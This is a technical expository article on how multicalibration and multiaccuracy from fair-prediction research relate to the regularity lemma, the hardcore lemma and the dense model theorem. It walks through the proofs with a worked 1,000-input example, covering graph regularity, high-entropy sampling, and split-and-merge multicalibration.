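# Multicalibration and the regularity, hardcore and dense model theorems of complexity theory

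## Tests, predictors and what it means to pass

Complexity theory is the study of how much computation problems need. Several of its theorems guarantee that for any function on a finite set of inputs, however hard to compute, there is a fairly easy-to-compute function that a chosen collection of tests cannot distinguish from it. The basic one is the regularity lemma. Multicalibration, a concept from research on fairness in prediction, strengthens it. Mathematicians use these two to derive the hardcore lemma, about the inputs on which a function is hardest to guess, and the dense model theorem, which Ben Green and Terence Tao needed for their proof that the primes contain arbitrarily long arithmetic progressions (runs of numbers with equal gaps). The same methods give ways to measure how random an output looks to an observer with limited computing power.

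### The definition of passing

The domain X is a finite set of inputs, and the probability distribution D specifies how likely each input is. In a lending problem, X might be the set of descriptions of all loan applicants. In complexity theory, X is usually the set of all n-bit strings, each equally likely. The target function g maps each input x to the probability that the outcome at x is 1. If g takes only the values 0 and 1, the input determines the outcome.

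Nothing else restricts g. Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan (2008) stress in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution* that their version of the regularity lemma covers even randomly chosen functions, which have no short description.

A predictor h is another function from X to the numbers between 0 and 1, meant to stand in for g. Complexity theorists call it a simulator. Since g itself is a perfect predictor, the problem is only interesting when h has to be much simpler than g. A simple h cannot in general equal a complicated g, so h has to be judged by a looser standard than equality.

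The test class F supplies that standard. It is a collection of functions from X to the interval from 0 to 1, fixed before anyone builds the predictor. F might contain all circuits up to some size s, where a circuit is a network of elementary logical operations and its size is the number of wires. In the study of fair prediction, each test usually represents a group of people and equals 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) suggests groups described by a conjunction of four attributes or by a small decision tree.

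The last ingredient is a tolerance ε, a small positive number. The predictor h is multiaccurate for F, with tolerance ε, if every f in F satisfies

|E[f(x) · (g(x) − h(x))]| ≤ ε,

where E is the average over inputs drawn from D. For a test that marks out a group, the expression adds up the errors of the predictor over the group and divides by the size of the whole domain. Overestimates and underestimates inside the group cancel.

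The definition above averages over the whole population, so a group with one input in every hundred can contribute at most 0.01 to the average. At ε = 0.01, the definition therefore guarantees nothing for that group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues were concerned with how particular groups are treated, so they divide by the size of the group instead and consider only groups that make up at least a fraction γ of the population. Getting an error of at most α within every such group from the definition above requires ε = αγ.

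Trevisan and colleagues wrote down the same inequality, and their word for it was indistinguishability. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*, took this exact match between the two definitions as their starting point. To see why the complexity theorists' word fits, imagine a game. Someone draws an input x from D and then an outcome y, which is 1 with probability g(x) in the real version of the game and with probability h(x) in the simulated version. A test T now receives the pair (x, y) and outputs 1 or 0. In the real version its average output is E[g(x)·T(x,1) + (1 − g(x))·T(x,0)], and the simulated version has h in place of g. Subtracting one from the other leaves

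E[(g(x) − h(x)) · (T(x,1) − T(x,0))].

This is the multiaccuracy expression again, with T(x,1) − T(x,0) as the test. If T(x,1) and T(x,0) both belong to F as functions of x, then the real and simulated games differ by at most 2ε when the predictor is multiaccurate. Conversely, any f in F gives a test on pairs that outputs f(x) when the outcome is 1 and 0 otherwise. Its advantage in the game equals the multiaccuracy error for f. The two notions are therefore the same, apart from a small adjustment to F that accounts for the extra input y.

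*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) builds a theory of prediction on this game. Its example is a medical board auditing a program that estimates five-year survival. The board receives patient files, each with an outcome attached, and has to decide whether the outcomes really occurred or were drawn at random from the program's probabilities. In the basic version, the board does not see those probabilities, and the requirement is equivalent to multiaccuracy for a closely related class of tests.

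They also point out that the word "test" is ambiguous. In work on weather forecasting and similar subjects, a test is something a good forecaster should pass, and a higher chance of passing is better. Here, a test is what cryptographers call a distinguisher, and neither output, 1 or 0, is better than the other. A predictor passes if the test outputs 1 with the same frequency under the predictor as in reality, within ε, so it can fail by making that frequency too high or too low.

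### An example with 1,000 inputs

Suppose the domain has 1,000 equally likely inputs, 500 in group A and 500 in group B. The target g is 1 on 250 inputs in A and 450 inputs in B, and 0 on the rest. The tests in F are all the functions whose value depends only on an input's group.

Let h be 0.5 on all of A and 0.9 on all of B. The errors sum to zero within each group, and every test in F is constant on each group, so h passes all of them with ε = 0. Yet for an individual input in A, h is no better than a coin flip, and on B it gives the proportion of outcomes that are 1 but does not identify the 50 inputs whose outcome is 0.

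This may not be a defect of h. Dwork and colleagues describe a case that looks just like group A, where every outcome is fixed in advance, half of them 1 and half 0, but no efficient procedure can guess which inputs belong to which half. They argue that predicting 1/2 everywhere then captures the best understanding that limited computation allows. An observer with that limited computation could not tell the fixed outcomes from real coin flips.

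The argument depends on the limits placed on the observer. If we add to F a test that equals 1 on the 250 inputs of A whose outcome is 1, and 0 elsewhere, then h fails at any tolerance below 0.125, because it is too low by 0.5 on those inputs and they make up a quarter of the domain. In the extreme case, g takes only the values 0 and 1, and F contains both g and 1 − g. Adding the two corresponding inequalities shows that the average of |g(x) − h(x)| is at most 2ε, so h must agree closely with g almost everywhere. How much a passing predictor has in common with the truth therefore depends on F, and reporting that a predictor passes without naming F tells the reader very little.

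Trevisan and colleagues make a related remark about the regularity lemma. When g is hard to compute, the predictor may be wrong on a great many inputs, but roughly speaking, the tests cannot separate those inputs from the ones on which it is right.

### Calibration, hardness, density and complexity

A predictor can be multiaccurate despite large errors, because errors in opposite directions cancel. For example, it could still output 0.9 on B but, on A, output 1 wherever the outcome is 0 and 0 wherever it is 1. It would be wrong about all 500 inputs in A, but its average there would still be 0.5, so it would pass every test in F.

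Calibration rules this out. A predictor is calibrated if, for each value v it predicts, about a fraction v of the inputs given that value have outcome 1. When a calibrated forecaster announces an 80% chance of rain, it rains about eight times in ten. The reversed predictor is far from calibrated, since none of the 250 inputs for which it predicts 1 has outcome 1. Philip Dawid proposed calibration in the early 1980s as a minimum requirement for forecasts.

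Calibration alone has a different weakness, since a calibrated predictor can still be wrong on average within a group. The constant prediction 0.7 on all 1,000 inputs is perfectly calibrated, because 700 of them have outcome 1, but it is too high for A and too low for B. The table compares the three predictors. Its middle columns give the average of f(x)·(g(x) − h(x)), where f is the test that picks out each group.

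| Predictor | Test for A | Test for B | Calibrated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on A, 0.9 on B | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 0.7 everywhere | −0.1 | +0.1 | yes |
| reversed truth on A, 0.9 on B | 0 | 0 | no |

Calibrated multiaccuracy requires both properties, and only the first of the three predictors has them. Multicalibration also requires the predictor to pass every test separately on each set of inputs that share a prediction.

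A target g that takes only the values 0 and 1 is δ-hard for a class of functions if every function in the class gets g wrong on at least a fraction δ of the inputs. In the example, a function that depends only on the group does best by guessing 1 on B, where it makes 50 errors, and it makes 250 errors on A whatever it guesses. That is 300 errors in 1,000, so g is 0.3-hard for such functions. If the class contains the two constant functions, hardness cannot exceed 1/2, because one of them is right on at least half of the inputs. Hardness close to 1/2 therefore means that no function in the class does noticeably better than a coin flip. The hardcore lemma concerns sets of inputs on which this happens.

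Density measures how much of the domain a distribution covers. One distribution has density δ in another if it gives no point more than 1/δ times the probability that the other gives it. Choosing uniformly from group A gives each member probability 1/500 instead of 1/1,000, so the density is 0.5, which is A's share of the domain. The definition also applies to uneven weightings. If a rule picks A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and then a random member of the chosen group, each input in A gets 1.6 times its original probability, so the density is 1/1.6 = 0.625.

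The fourth notion quantifies "fairly simple". The complexity of a function relative to F is the number of calls to functions in F needed to compute it, together with the amount of other computation required. The predictor in the example equals 0.9 − 0.4·f(x), where f is the test for membership in A, so computing it takes one call to f and a little arithmetic.

Casacuberta and colleagues write the complexity of a predictor as a pair (t, q), meaning a circuit of size t that makes q calls to tests in F. If every test is a circuit of size s, the predictor fits into a circuit of size t + s·q. With tests of size 10,000, a predictor that makes 100 calls and needs 5,000 wires of its own has size 1,005,000, nearly all of it due to the calls. The number t has to grow at least a little with the domain, because reading an input takes about log |X| wires, but q can stay the same however large the domain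 is. This is why the theorems are useful in combinatorics, where usually only q matters.

### How separate lines of work met

Researchers in several fields developed parts of these ideas without a common vocabulary. In the 1970s Endre Szemerédi proved a regularity lemma for graphs, which are networks of points joined by edges. It shows that any large graph can be divided into a bounded number of pieces so that the edges between them look randomly placed. In the 1990s Alan Frieze and Ravi Kannan found a weaker version with much simpler approximations. Their lemma fits the definitions above if the inputs are pairs of points, g is 1 on pairs joined by an edge, and each test picks out the pairs with one end in some set S and the other in some set T.

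Russell Impagliazzo's hardcore lemma of 1995 came from the study of functions that are hard to compute on average. The dense model theorem came from number theory, in Green and Tao's work on the primes and Tao's work with Tamar Ziegler. If a very sparse set of integers makes up a sizeable share of a set that looks random, the theorem replaces the sparse set with one that fills a sizeable part of the whole domain.

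By 2008 mathematicians knew that these results were related. Repeatedly partitioning the domain proved all of them, but with complexity exponential in 1/ε. Two more efficient techniques covered the hardcore lemma and a nonconstructive form of the dense model theorem. Trevisan and colleagues then proved an abstract regularity lemma, the first theorem of the family in the form used here, and derived all three results from it with complexity polynomial in 1/ε.

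Multicalibration came from research on fair prediction, outside complexity theory. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues worried about a lender whose software gives everyone in a community the same low score because its members rarely repay, which shuts out those who would. Such a score can be perfectly calibrated for the community as a whole. They therefore proposed requiring calibration on every group that a given class of computations can identify, and named this multicalibration. They also described a procedure for a weaker requirement, accuracy on average for each group, which was later called multiaccuracy, and credited the procedure's discovery to Trevisan and colleagues.

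Ideas have since moved in both directions between algorithmic fairness and complexity theory. Dwork, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back*, showed that multiaccuracy corresponds to the Frieze–Kannan regularity lemma, and a strict form of multicalibration to Szemerédi's original regularity lemma. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan used multicalibration to prove stronger versions of the hardcore lemma and the dense model theorem. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026), in *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy*, found that calibration over the whole domain together with a form of multiaccuracy is enough for some of the main applications, and is much easier to achieve than full multicalibration.

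## Building a predictor that no test in the class can tell from the truth

The regularity lemma provides a multiaccurate predictor of limited complexity for every target function. Trevisan and colleagues stated it for any finite domain X with a probability distribution D, any test class F, any target g and any tolerance ε > 0. There is then a predictor h, with values between 0 and 1, such that

- h is multiaccurate for F with tolerance ε,
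- E[h] = E[g], and
- the complexity of h relative to F is at most polynomial in 1/ε.

A function has complexity at most C if it can be computed from at most C functions in F using at most C operations. The permitted operations are adding, multiplying, multiplying by a constant, and applying a threshold, which gives 1 if a number reaches some cutoff and 0 otherwise.

The bound on complexity depends only on ε, and not on g or on the size of the domain.

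Mathematicians in additive combinatorics, the study of patterns in sets of numbers, usually write the result as a decomposition, g = h + (g − h). The function h is the structured part, and the remainder g − h has almost no correlation with any test. Tao's *Structure and randomness in combinatorics* (2007) describes this as a general strategy for handling large objects about which nothing is known. One splits the object, treats the structured part with algebra or geometry, and shows that the random-looking part contributes almost nothing.

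### Correcting one failed test at a time

The shorter of the two proofs by Trevisan and colleagues builds h by repeated correction.

1. Start with a constant, say h = 1/2 everywhere.
2. Look for a test f in F with |E[f(x)·(g(x) − h(x))]| > ε. If there is none, stop, because h passes.
3. If there is one, and h is too low on it, add η·f(x) to h(x) at every x, where η is a small fixed step. If h is too high on it, subtract η·f(x).
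4. Wherever the result lies outside the range from 0 to 1, use the nearest endpoint as the prediction. Go back to step 2.

Each round adds one call to one test, so h makes at most as many calls as there are rounds. This procedure is a form of boosting, which in machine learning means combining many rules that are each only slightly informative into one good rule. Here, each failed test is a slightly informative rule about where h goes wrong.

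Of the 1,000 inputs from before, 500 are in group A, where g averages 0.5, and 500 are in group B, where g averages 0.9. The tests depend only on the group. Let ε = 0.05 and η = 0.1, and let f be the test that equals 1 on B and 0 on A.

| After round | h on A | h on B | E[f·(g − h)] | Average of (g − h)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.215 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.190 |
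| 3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.175 |

After three rounds, the gap has fallen to the tolerance and no other test has a larger gap, so the process stops. The predictor is now 0.5 + 0.3·f(x). It is still 0.1 too low on B, but this is within the tolerance because B is only half of the domain.

The final predictor depends on which failed test one corrects at each step. At the start, the test that equals 1 everywhere has the same gap of 0.20 as the test for B. Correcting that one first raises h to 0.6 on both groups, and two corrections on B then raise it to 0.8 there. This predictor also passes. The lemma guarantees that some passing predictor exists, and there are usually many.

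### Why the process stops

Leave out the clipping in step 4 for the moment. The proof then follows an argument that Frieze and Kannan used for graphs, and it keeps track of the average squared error, E[(g − h)²]. Adding η·f to h lowers this quantity by

2η·E[f·(g − h)] − η²·E[f²].

Since h fails the test, the first term is larger than 2ηε. Since f never exceeds 1, the second is at most η². With η = ε, the squared error falls by more than ε² each round. A subtraction works the same way, with −f in place of f. The error starts at no more than 1 and cannot go below 0, so there are at most 1/ε² rounds. If h starts at 1/2, the initial error is at most 1/4, which improves the bound to 1/(4ε²), or 100 rounds at ε = 0.05.

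The example needed only three rounds, partly because its step η was twice the tolerance ε. That step would be too big for an arbitrary test, since the guaranteed progress 2ηε − η² is zero at η = 2ε. It is safe here because the test for B is 0 on half of the domain, so E[f²] = 1/2 and each round makes at least 0.005 of progress.

Tao gives the same argument for vectors in any space with an inner product, a measure of how much two vectors point in the same direction. In each round, his version adds the multiple of the test f that lowers the squared error most. In the example, that multiple is 0.4, so one round raises h on B from 0.5 to 0.9.

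The simple argument lets h leave the range from 0 to 1, so its values may not be valid probabilities. If an input belongs to ten overlapping groups and h is too low on all ten, ten corrections of 0.1 can raise its prediction from 0.5 to 1.5. After 1/ε² steps of size ε, a value can be as large as 1/ε, which is 20 when ε = 0.05.

### Keeping the predictions between 0 and 1

There are two ways to clip, and they behave differently in the proof. One is to replace each out-of-range value with the nearest endpoint and continue updating from the clipped value. Since g(x) lies between 0 and 1, moving a prediction of 1.5 down to 1 brings it closer to g(x). This kind of clipping therefore never increases the squared error, and the simple argument works unchanged.

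The algorithms for fair prediction clip in this way. Dwork and colleagues, in the paper that matched multiaccuracy with graph regularity, identify the method as projected gradient descent, a standard optimisation procedure. To explain more generally why it works, they treat each input as having its own forecaster, who revises a forecast after every round. A revision rule has "no regret" if the forecaster's average loss ends up within ε of the average loss of the best fixed choice over the same rounds. They prove that every rule with this property, applied at all inputs at once, produces a predictor that passes the tests. One alternative to projected gradient descent multiplies probabilities by a factor instead of adding to them. It is more efficient when there are many possible outcomes, but a bad starting point hurts it more.

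Trevisan and colleagues keep the raw running total of all the corrections at each input and clip a copy of it to get the prediction. The final predictor is then one sum of tests, clipped once, whereas the other method nests a clip inside every step. But the squared-error argument no longer works. Suppose the running total at some input is 1.5, so the prediction is 1. If a test then fails because h is too high there, and the correction lowers the total to 1.4, the prediction is still 1. If the same thing happens for most of the inputs that made the test fail, the squared error hardly falls in that round.

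The preliminary 2008 version of the paper gets around this with a pairing argument. It uses a scale from −1 to 1, on which h starts at 0 and every test takes only the values −1 and 1. In each round, the prediction h(x) for a fixed input x moves up by η, moves down by η, or stays at an endpoint. The round's score at x is f(x)·(g(x) − h(x)), where h(x) is the prediction before the correction and f is the test used to correct it, with its sign reversed if h was too high on that test. Because h fails the test in every round, the score averaged over all inputs always exceeds ε, so the average total after T rounds is more than εT.

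At any single input, though, the total cannot grow that quickly. Suppose h(x) rises from v to v + η in one round and falls back to v in a later one. The scores are g(x) − v and v + η − g(x), which add up to η whatever g(x) is. For instance, if g(x) = 0.3 and h(x) goes from 0 to 0.1 and back, the scores are 0.3 and −0.2, which add up to 0.1. So each upward move paired with a downward move over the same interval adds only η to the total.

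An upward move over an interval has to be followed by a downward one before the next upward move can happen, so each interval has at most one unpaired move. There are 2/η intervals between −1 and 1, and an unpaired score is at most 2, which gives 4/η in all. While h(x) is stuck at the top, g(x) − h(x) is zero or negative, and upward corrections are at least as frequent as downward ones because the running total has stayed at or above 1. Those rounds together contribute nothing positive, and the same is true at the bottom. Hence

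εT < 4/η + ηT/2,

and with η = ε this becomes T < 8/ε².

The pairing depends on every correction being exactly one step up or down, so the tests have to be two-valued. This restriction loses very little generality. If a test f takes values throughout the range from −1 to 1, we can choose a cutoff t uniformly at random from that range and use the test that equals 1 where f(x) is at least t and −1 elsewhere. The average of this new test over t is f(x), so for at least one cutoff its gap is at least as large as that of f.

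In the version published in 2009, Trevisan and colleagues replaced the pairing with a second bookkeeping term. Write s for the running total and h for its clipped copy. Their measure of error is

E[(g − h)² + 2·(h − s)·(g − h)].

The added term is zero when the total s is within range. Otherwise it is never negative, because h − s and g − h are both at most zero when s is above 1 and both at least zero when s is below the range. In the earlier case, where the total drops from 1.5 to 1.4 and the prediction stays at 1, the term falls by 0.2·(1 − g(x)), which is exactly the progress missing from the squared error. With this measure, each round again makes progress of at least ε², and the bound returns to 1/ε². The bound also holds for tests that take intermediate values, and its order of magnitude is the best possible for constructions that use the tests only by calling them.

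The predictor h must still satisfy E[h] = E[g]. Adding the constant test 1 to F forces the two averages to within ε of each other. Mixing h with the constant 1 in the right proportion closes the gap if h is too low on average, and mixing it with the constant 0 does so if h is too high. All of these changes go in one direction, so their average size equals the gap, which is at most ε, and no test's advantage in telling h from g grows by more than ε. In the example, h averages 0.65 and g averages 0.7. Mixing in the constant 1 with weight 1/7 changes the predictions to about 0.571 on A and 0.829 on B. This corrects the average, but the prediction for A, which was right before, is now slightly too high.

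### A proof from game theory

The other proof in the paper of Trevisan and colleagues turns the construction into a game between two players, a builder and an examiner. The builder picks a predictor h of complexity at most t whose average equals that of g. The examiner picks a test f from F, or its negative, and wins the amount E[f·(g − h)]. Either player may also choose at random according to fixed odds, which is called a mixed strategy. The min-max theorem, a basic result about such games, leaves two possibilities:

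- the builder has a mixture of predictors against which no test wins more than ε/2, or
- the examiner has a mixture of tests that wins more than ε/2 against every predictor the builder is allowed to choose.

Suppose for contradiction that the examiner's mixture exists, so that it wins more than ε/2 against every allowed predictor. The average of about log(1/ε)/ε² tests drawn at random from the mixture is close to the whole mixture at almost every input. Rounded to multiples of ε/10, this average takes only about 10/ε different values, which divide the domain into regions. The builder can answer with the average of g on each region. Since the rounded function is constant on each region, its average product with this predictor equals its average product with g, and the examiner wins only a small rounding error. The predictor is also simple enough to be allowed, provided that t is a suitable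 multiple of log(1/ε)/ε². This contradicts the assumption.

On the 1,000 inputs, the examiner's best test against a constant prediction checks whether an input is in B. This test splits the inputs into regions A and B, and the builder predicts 0.5 on A and 0.9 on B.

So the builder's mixture exists. It might involve a very large number of predictors, but again a random sample of about log(1/ε)/ε² of them has nearly the same average. Let h be that sample average. On every test, the average of h is within ε of the average of g. The complexity of h is the number of predictors in the sample times the complexity of each, which is of order (1/ε⁴)·log²(1/ε), compared with 1/ε² for the correction method. At ε = 0.05, 1/ε⁴ is 160,000 and 1/ε² is 400.

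The min-max theorem also proves that a good mixture exists without giving a practical way to find it, whereas anyone who can find failed tests can carry out the correction method. The game-theoretic argument comes from Noam Nisan's proof of the hardcore lemma, which uses it in the same way. The dependence can also be reversed. *Algorithmic Dense Model Theorems, Decompositions, and Regularity Theorems* uses Thomas Holenstein's strong form of the hardcore lemma to derive a decomposition theorem that implies the regularity lemma.

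### A proof by splitting the domain

The oldest method, which Green, Tao and Ziegler used in their work on primes, partitions the domain instead of adding tests together. On each piece, the predictor h is the average of g over that piece. The partition starts as a single piece. Whenever h fails a test f, the method splits every piece into the inputs where f is 1 and those where f is 0, and recomputes the averages.

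Progress is measurable through the average of h², which Tao calls the energy. Let h be the old predictor and h′ the new one. Because f is constant on each new piece, and h′ has the same average as g on that piece, E[f·(g − h)] equals E[f·(h′ − h)]. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this is at most the square root of E[(h′ − h)²], so a gap of more than ε means that E[(h′ − h)²] is more than ε². And because h is itself the average of h′ over each old piece, Pythagoras' theorem gives

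E[h′²] = E[h²] + E[(h′ − h)²].

The energy therefore rises by more than ε² in each round and cannot exceed 1, so again there are at most 1/ε² rounds. If a test takes intermediate values, one can first cut its range into short intervals and then split each piece according to which interval the test's value falls in.

In the example, this method starts by predicting 0.7 everywhere. The test for B has a gap of 0.1, so the method splits the domain into A and B and predicts 0.5 on A and 0.9 on B. One round is enough, and it raises the energy from 0.49 to 0.53.

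Averaging g over each piece also keeps the predictor's values between 0 and 1, gives it the same overall average as g, and makes it calibrated, since calibration requires each value to equal the average of g over the points that receive it. Tao emphasises the control over the size of the values, which a plain sum of tests lacks and which matters when g is supported on a very sparse set.

The method can require a lot of computation because it can create so many pieces. After k rounds there can be 2^k of them, one for each pattern of answers to k tests, and h may take an unrelated value on each. At ε = 0.1 the bound permits 100 rounds and about 10^30 pieces. Computing h means running k tests and looking up the value of h in a table with up to 2^k entries. Reingold, Trevisan and colleagues make this point about the corresponding proof of the dense model theorem in *Dense Subsets of Pseudorandom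 Sets* (2008). The number of tests is polynomial in 1/ε, but the function that combines their answers can be arbitrary, so the best general bound on its circuit size is exponential in k and hence in 1/ε.

In the correction method, by contrast, h depends on the tests only through their sum, and a small circuit can add k numbers. Casacuberta and colleagues measure circuit size by a pair (t, q), where q counts calls to tests and t counts all the other wires. Both methods keep q at about 1/ε², but with splitting t can grow exponentially in 1/ε. This matters little to a combinatorialist who only cares about q. In cryptography, however, ε is often one over a polynomial in the input length, so a circuit exponential in 1/ε is too large for the theorem to be usable.

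### Circuits as tests

If F consists of all circuits of size at most s, the predictor is a circuit of size s times a polynomial in 1/ε. It may therefore be larger than the tests it passes, and a predictor of fixed size cannot, in general, pass tests of every polynomial size.

A predictor that passes can still be a poor approximation of g, as it was on group A. Even so, Trevisan and colleagues show that when g takes only the values 0 and 1, the predictor from the lemma is close to the best approximation that the test class can offer. For every f in F,

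E[|f − g|] ≥ ½·E[|h − g|] − ε.

To see why, we return to the scale from −1 to 1, where the average error of f is 1 − E[f·g], so f can be accurate only if it correlates with g. We can write g as (g − h)/2 + (g + h)/2. The test f has almost no correlation with g − h, and its correlation with (g + h)/2 is at most the average of |g + h|/2. Since g is −1 or 1, |g + h| equals 2 − |g − h|. So if h has a large average error, the correlation of f with g is well below 1, and f has a substantial error too.

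The factor ½ allows for a gap that can occur. On the 1,000 inputs, the predictor with 0.5 on A and 0.9 on B has an average error of 0.34. The test that equals 1 on B and 0 on A is wrong on 300 inputs, so its error is only 0.30. A predictor that gives accurate probabilities can therefore have a slightly larger error than one that rounds them to 0 or 1.

### Graphs and their cuts

For a graph, the inputs are pairs of vertices, all equally likely, and each test picks out the pairs between two disjoint sets of vertices S and T. A predictor is a graph with weights between 0 and 1 on its edges. It passes if, for every such S and T, the total weight between them differs from the true number of edges between them by at most ε times the total number of vertex pairs in the graph.

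This is the weak regularity lemma of Frieze and Kannan. They proved that every graph has a partition of its vertices in which the edge densities between the parts predict the number of edges between any two disjoint sets, in the sense just described. The number of parts depends only on ε, not on the size of the graph.

The partition comes directly from the predictor. If h is built from k tests with sets S₁, T₁ up to S_k, T_k, we group the vertices by which of these 2k sets they belong to. This gives at most 2^(2k) parts, and h is constant on the pairs between any two of them. With k around 1/ε², this bound is exponential in 1/ε², but the weighted graph h has a much shorter description as a clipped sum of k cuts. Frieze and Kannan also had this short description, and their algorithm for approximating graphs relies on such sums.

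The lemma's guarantee about the density between two sets is weaker when the sets are smaller. A graph with 1,000 vertices has 499,500 pairs of vertices, so at ε = 0.01 the permitted error is 4,995 edges. Two sets of 400 vertices have 160,000 possible edges between them, so the predicted density is within about 3 percentage points of the true density. Two sets of 70 vertices have only 4,900 possible edges between them, fewer than the permitted error, so the lemma guarantees nothing about their density.

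Szemerédi's original lemma gives a better guarantee here, because for most pairs of its parts, the edges look evenly spread even between subsets that make up only a small fraction of the two parts. Tao derives the lemma from a stronger decomposition with a third, small error term, which allows the random-looking part to be far more random than the structured part is complex. The proof of this decomposition repeats the basic construction up to about 1/ε² times, and each repetition requires an accuracy that is a rapidly growing function, typically an exponential, of the complexity reached so far. The resulting bound on the complexity is a tower of exponentials whose height grows with 1/ε. Tao notes that such bounds seem to be unavoidable in many cases, including Szemerédi's lemma.

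### Sampling a distribution with high entropy

The application that gave the paper its title concerns randomness. Let Q be a probability distribution on n-bit strings in which no string has probability greater than 2^k/2^n. Then Q has density 2^(−k) in the uniform distribution. Cryptographers say that Q has min-entropy at least n − k, which means that its most likely outcome is no more likely than a particular sequence of n − k fair coin flips. Q is otherwise arbitrary, and it may be impossible to sample efficiently.

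Trevisan and colleagues prove that some distribution M has the same lower bound on its min-entropy, differs from Q by at most ε on every test circuit of size s, and can be sampled by a circuit of size s times a polynomial in 1/ε and 2^k. The proof takes a few lines once the lemma is available. Define

g(x) = 2^(n−k)·Q(x).

The limit on the probabilities of Q keeps g between 0 and 1, and the average of g over all strings is 2^(−k). We apply the lemma with all circuits of size s as tests and tolerance ε·2^(−k), and set M(x) = 2^(k−n)·h(x). The second condition of the lemma gives h the same average as g, so the probabilities M(x) add up to 1. Since h is at most 1, no string has probability greater than 2^k/2^n under M. For any test f, the averages of f under Q and M differ by 2^k·|E[f·(g − h)]|, which is at most ε.

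To draw a sample from M, pick a random string x and a random number r between 0 and 1. Output x if r ≤ h(x), and otherwise try again. On average this takes 2^k attempts.

The factor 2^k limits how far Q can be from uniform before the method becomes impractical. With k = 10 and ε = 0.1, the tolerance in the lemma is about 0.0001, so the bound of one over the tolerance squared allows about 100 million calls to tests, and a sample takes about 1,000 attempts. At k = 50, a sample would take about 10^15 attempts.

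Without the requirement on the min-entropy of M, the theorem would be easy to prove. One could draw a moderately long list of samples from Q, write the list into a circuit, and have the circuit output a random entry each time. If the list is long enough compared with s and 1/ε, no circuit of size s can tell these outputs from samples of Q. But this sampling circuit produces only the strings on its list, so its min-entropy is tiny. Trevisan and colleagues credit Elad Verbin with this observation. The regularity lemma gives a sampler whose min-entropy satisfies the same lower bound assumed for Q.

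## Making the predictor calibrated as well

Like the predictor that reversed the truth on group A, a predictor whose forecasts on A are unrelated to the truth can pass every test. Suppose we keep the prediction 0.9 on group B of the 1,000 inputs. For each input in group A, where half the outcomes are 1, we flip a fair coin and predict 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Suppose 250 flips come up heads, and half of the inputs with heads and half of those with tails have outcome 1. The predictions on A then average 0.5, which is correct, so the predictor passes every test that depends only on the group, with ε = 0. But its predictions, all 0 or 1, are wrong on 250 of the 500 inputs in A. Its average squared error on A is 0.5, twice that of predicting 0.5 throughout.

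One can build such a predictor without knowing g. Any irrelevant feature, such as whether an applicant's file number is odd, can replace the coin. Dwork, Lee and colleagues reduce the example to two inputs whose outcomes are both fair coin flips. The predictor gives 0 to one input and 1 to the other, and it has no error on the only test, the constant 1.

### Passing the tests on every piece

Multicalibration excludes such predictors because it applies the tests separately on each piece, meaning each set of inputs that receive the same prediction. Let v_P be the average of g on the piece P. The predictor is multicalibrated for F, with tolerance ε, if every test f in F and every piece P satisfy

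|E[f(x) · (g(x) − v_P) | x in P]| ≤ ε.

The original definition by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues uses the predicted value v instead of v_P. If a predictor meets that definition and F contains the constant test 1, v and v_P differ by at most ε, so resetting every prediction to v_P at most doubles the tolerance. The coin predictor is far from meeting the original definition, because the average of g is 0.5 where the prediction is 1. Resetting its predictions changes both 0 and 1 to 0.5, which recovers the sensible predictor, with 0.5 on A and 0.9 on B.

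Repairing the predictions on a tiny piece can take as many calls to tests as repairing them on a large one, and it hardly improves the predictor overall. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan therefore use an approximate version with a second parameter γ, which imposes the condition only on pieces of probability at least γ. This definition is meaningful only with a limit on the number of pieces, because a large domain can be cut into slightly more than 1/γ pieces, each of probability below γ, and then the condition applies to none of them. With k pieces, the exempt ones have total probability below γk, which is 2% for 20 pieces and γ = 0.001.

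### Splitting and merging

The splitting proof of the regularity lemma produces a calibrated predictor, but after k tests it may need a table with 2^k entries. Merging pieces with nearly equal predictions avoids this exponential growth. The count is simplest for a condition averaged over the pieces. For each test, the absolute values of its gaps on the pieces, weighted by the pieces' probabilities, must sum to at most ε. If the tests take only the values 0 and 1, the procedure is as follows.

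1. Start with the whole domain as a single piece, and predict the average of g.
2. Look for a test f whose weighted gaps add up to more than ε. If there is none, stop.
3. Split every piece into the inputs where f is 1 and those where f is 0, and predict the average of g on each part.
4. Merge all pieces whose predictions lie in the same interval of width ε, and predict the average of g on each merged piece. Go back to step 2.

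Some algorithms from research on fair prediction instead correct one failing piece at a time by adding a small multiple of f to the predictions on that piece.

Suppose, for example, that F also contains a test that picks out 100 inputs in B, including all 50 whose outcome is 0, and let ε = 0.03. The first round splits the domain into A, with prediction 0.5, and B, with prediction 0.9. The new test has a gap of 0.08 on B, because it picks out a fifth of B and the prediction on that fifth is 0.4 too high on average. B has probability 1/2, so the weighted gap is 0.04, which exceeds ε. The second round splits B into these 100 inputs, with prediction 0.5, and the other 400, with prediction 1. The 100 inputs now have the same prediction as A and join it, which leaves two pieces instead of the three that splitting alone would produce.

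The average of h² again measures progress. Let h′ be the predictor after a split. On each piece, the gap of f equals the average of f·(h′ − h), so the weighted gaps add up to at most E[|h′ − h|], and the square of this is at most E[(h′ − h)²]. When a test fails, the split therefore raises the average of h² by more than ε². Merging replaces predictions within an interval of width ε by their average, which lowers the average of h² by at most ε²/4, the largest variance possible in such an interval. Each round therefore raises the average of h² by more than 3ε²/4. Since this average cannot exceed 1, there are at most 4/(3ε²) rounds, or 133 at ε = 0.1.

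A circuit for h runs the chosen tests one after another. Between tests it stores only which piece the input is in, and a small table maps that piece and the next test's answer to the new piece. At ε = 0.1 there are at most 10 pieces, so each of the 133 tables has at most 20 entries. Splitting without merging requires keeping every earlier answer. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan recall that proofs that partition the domain once seemed to require exponential complexity, and they credit the merging steps with avoiding it.

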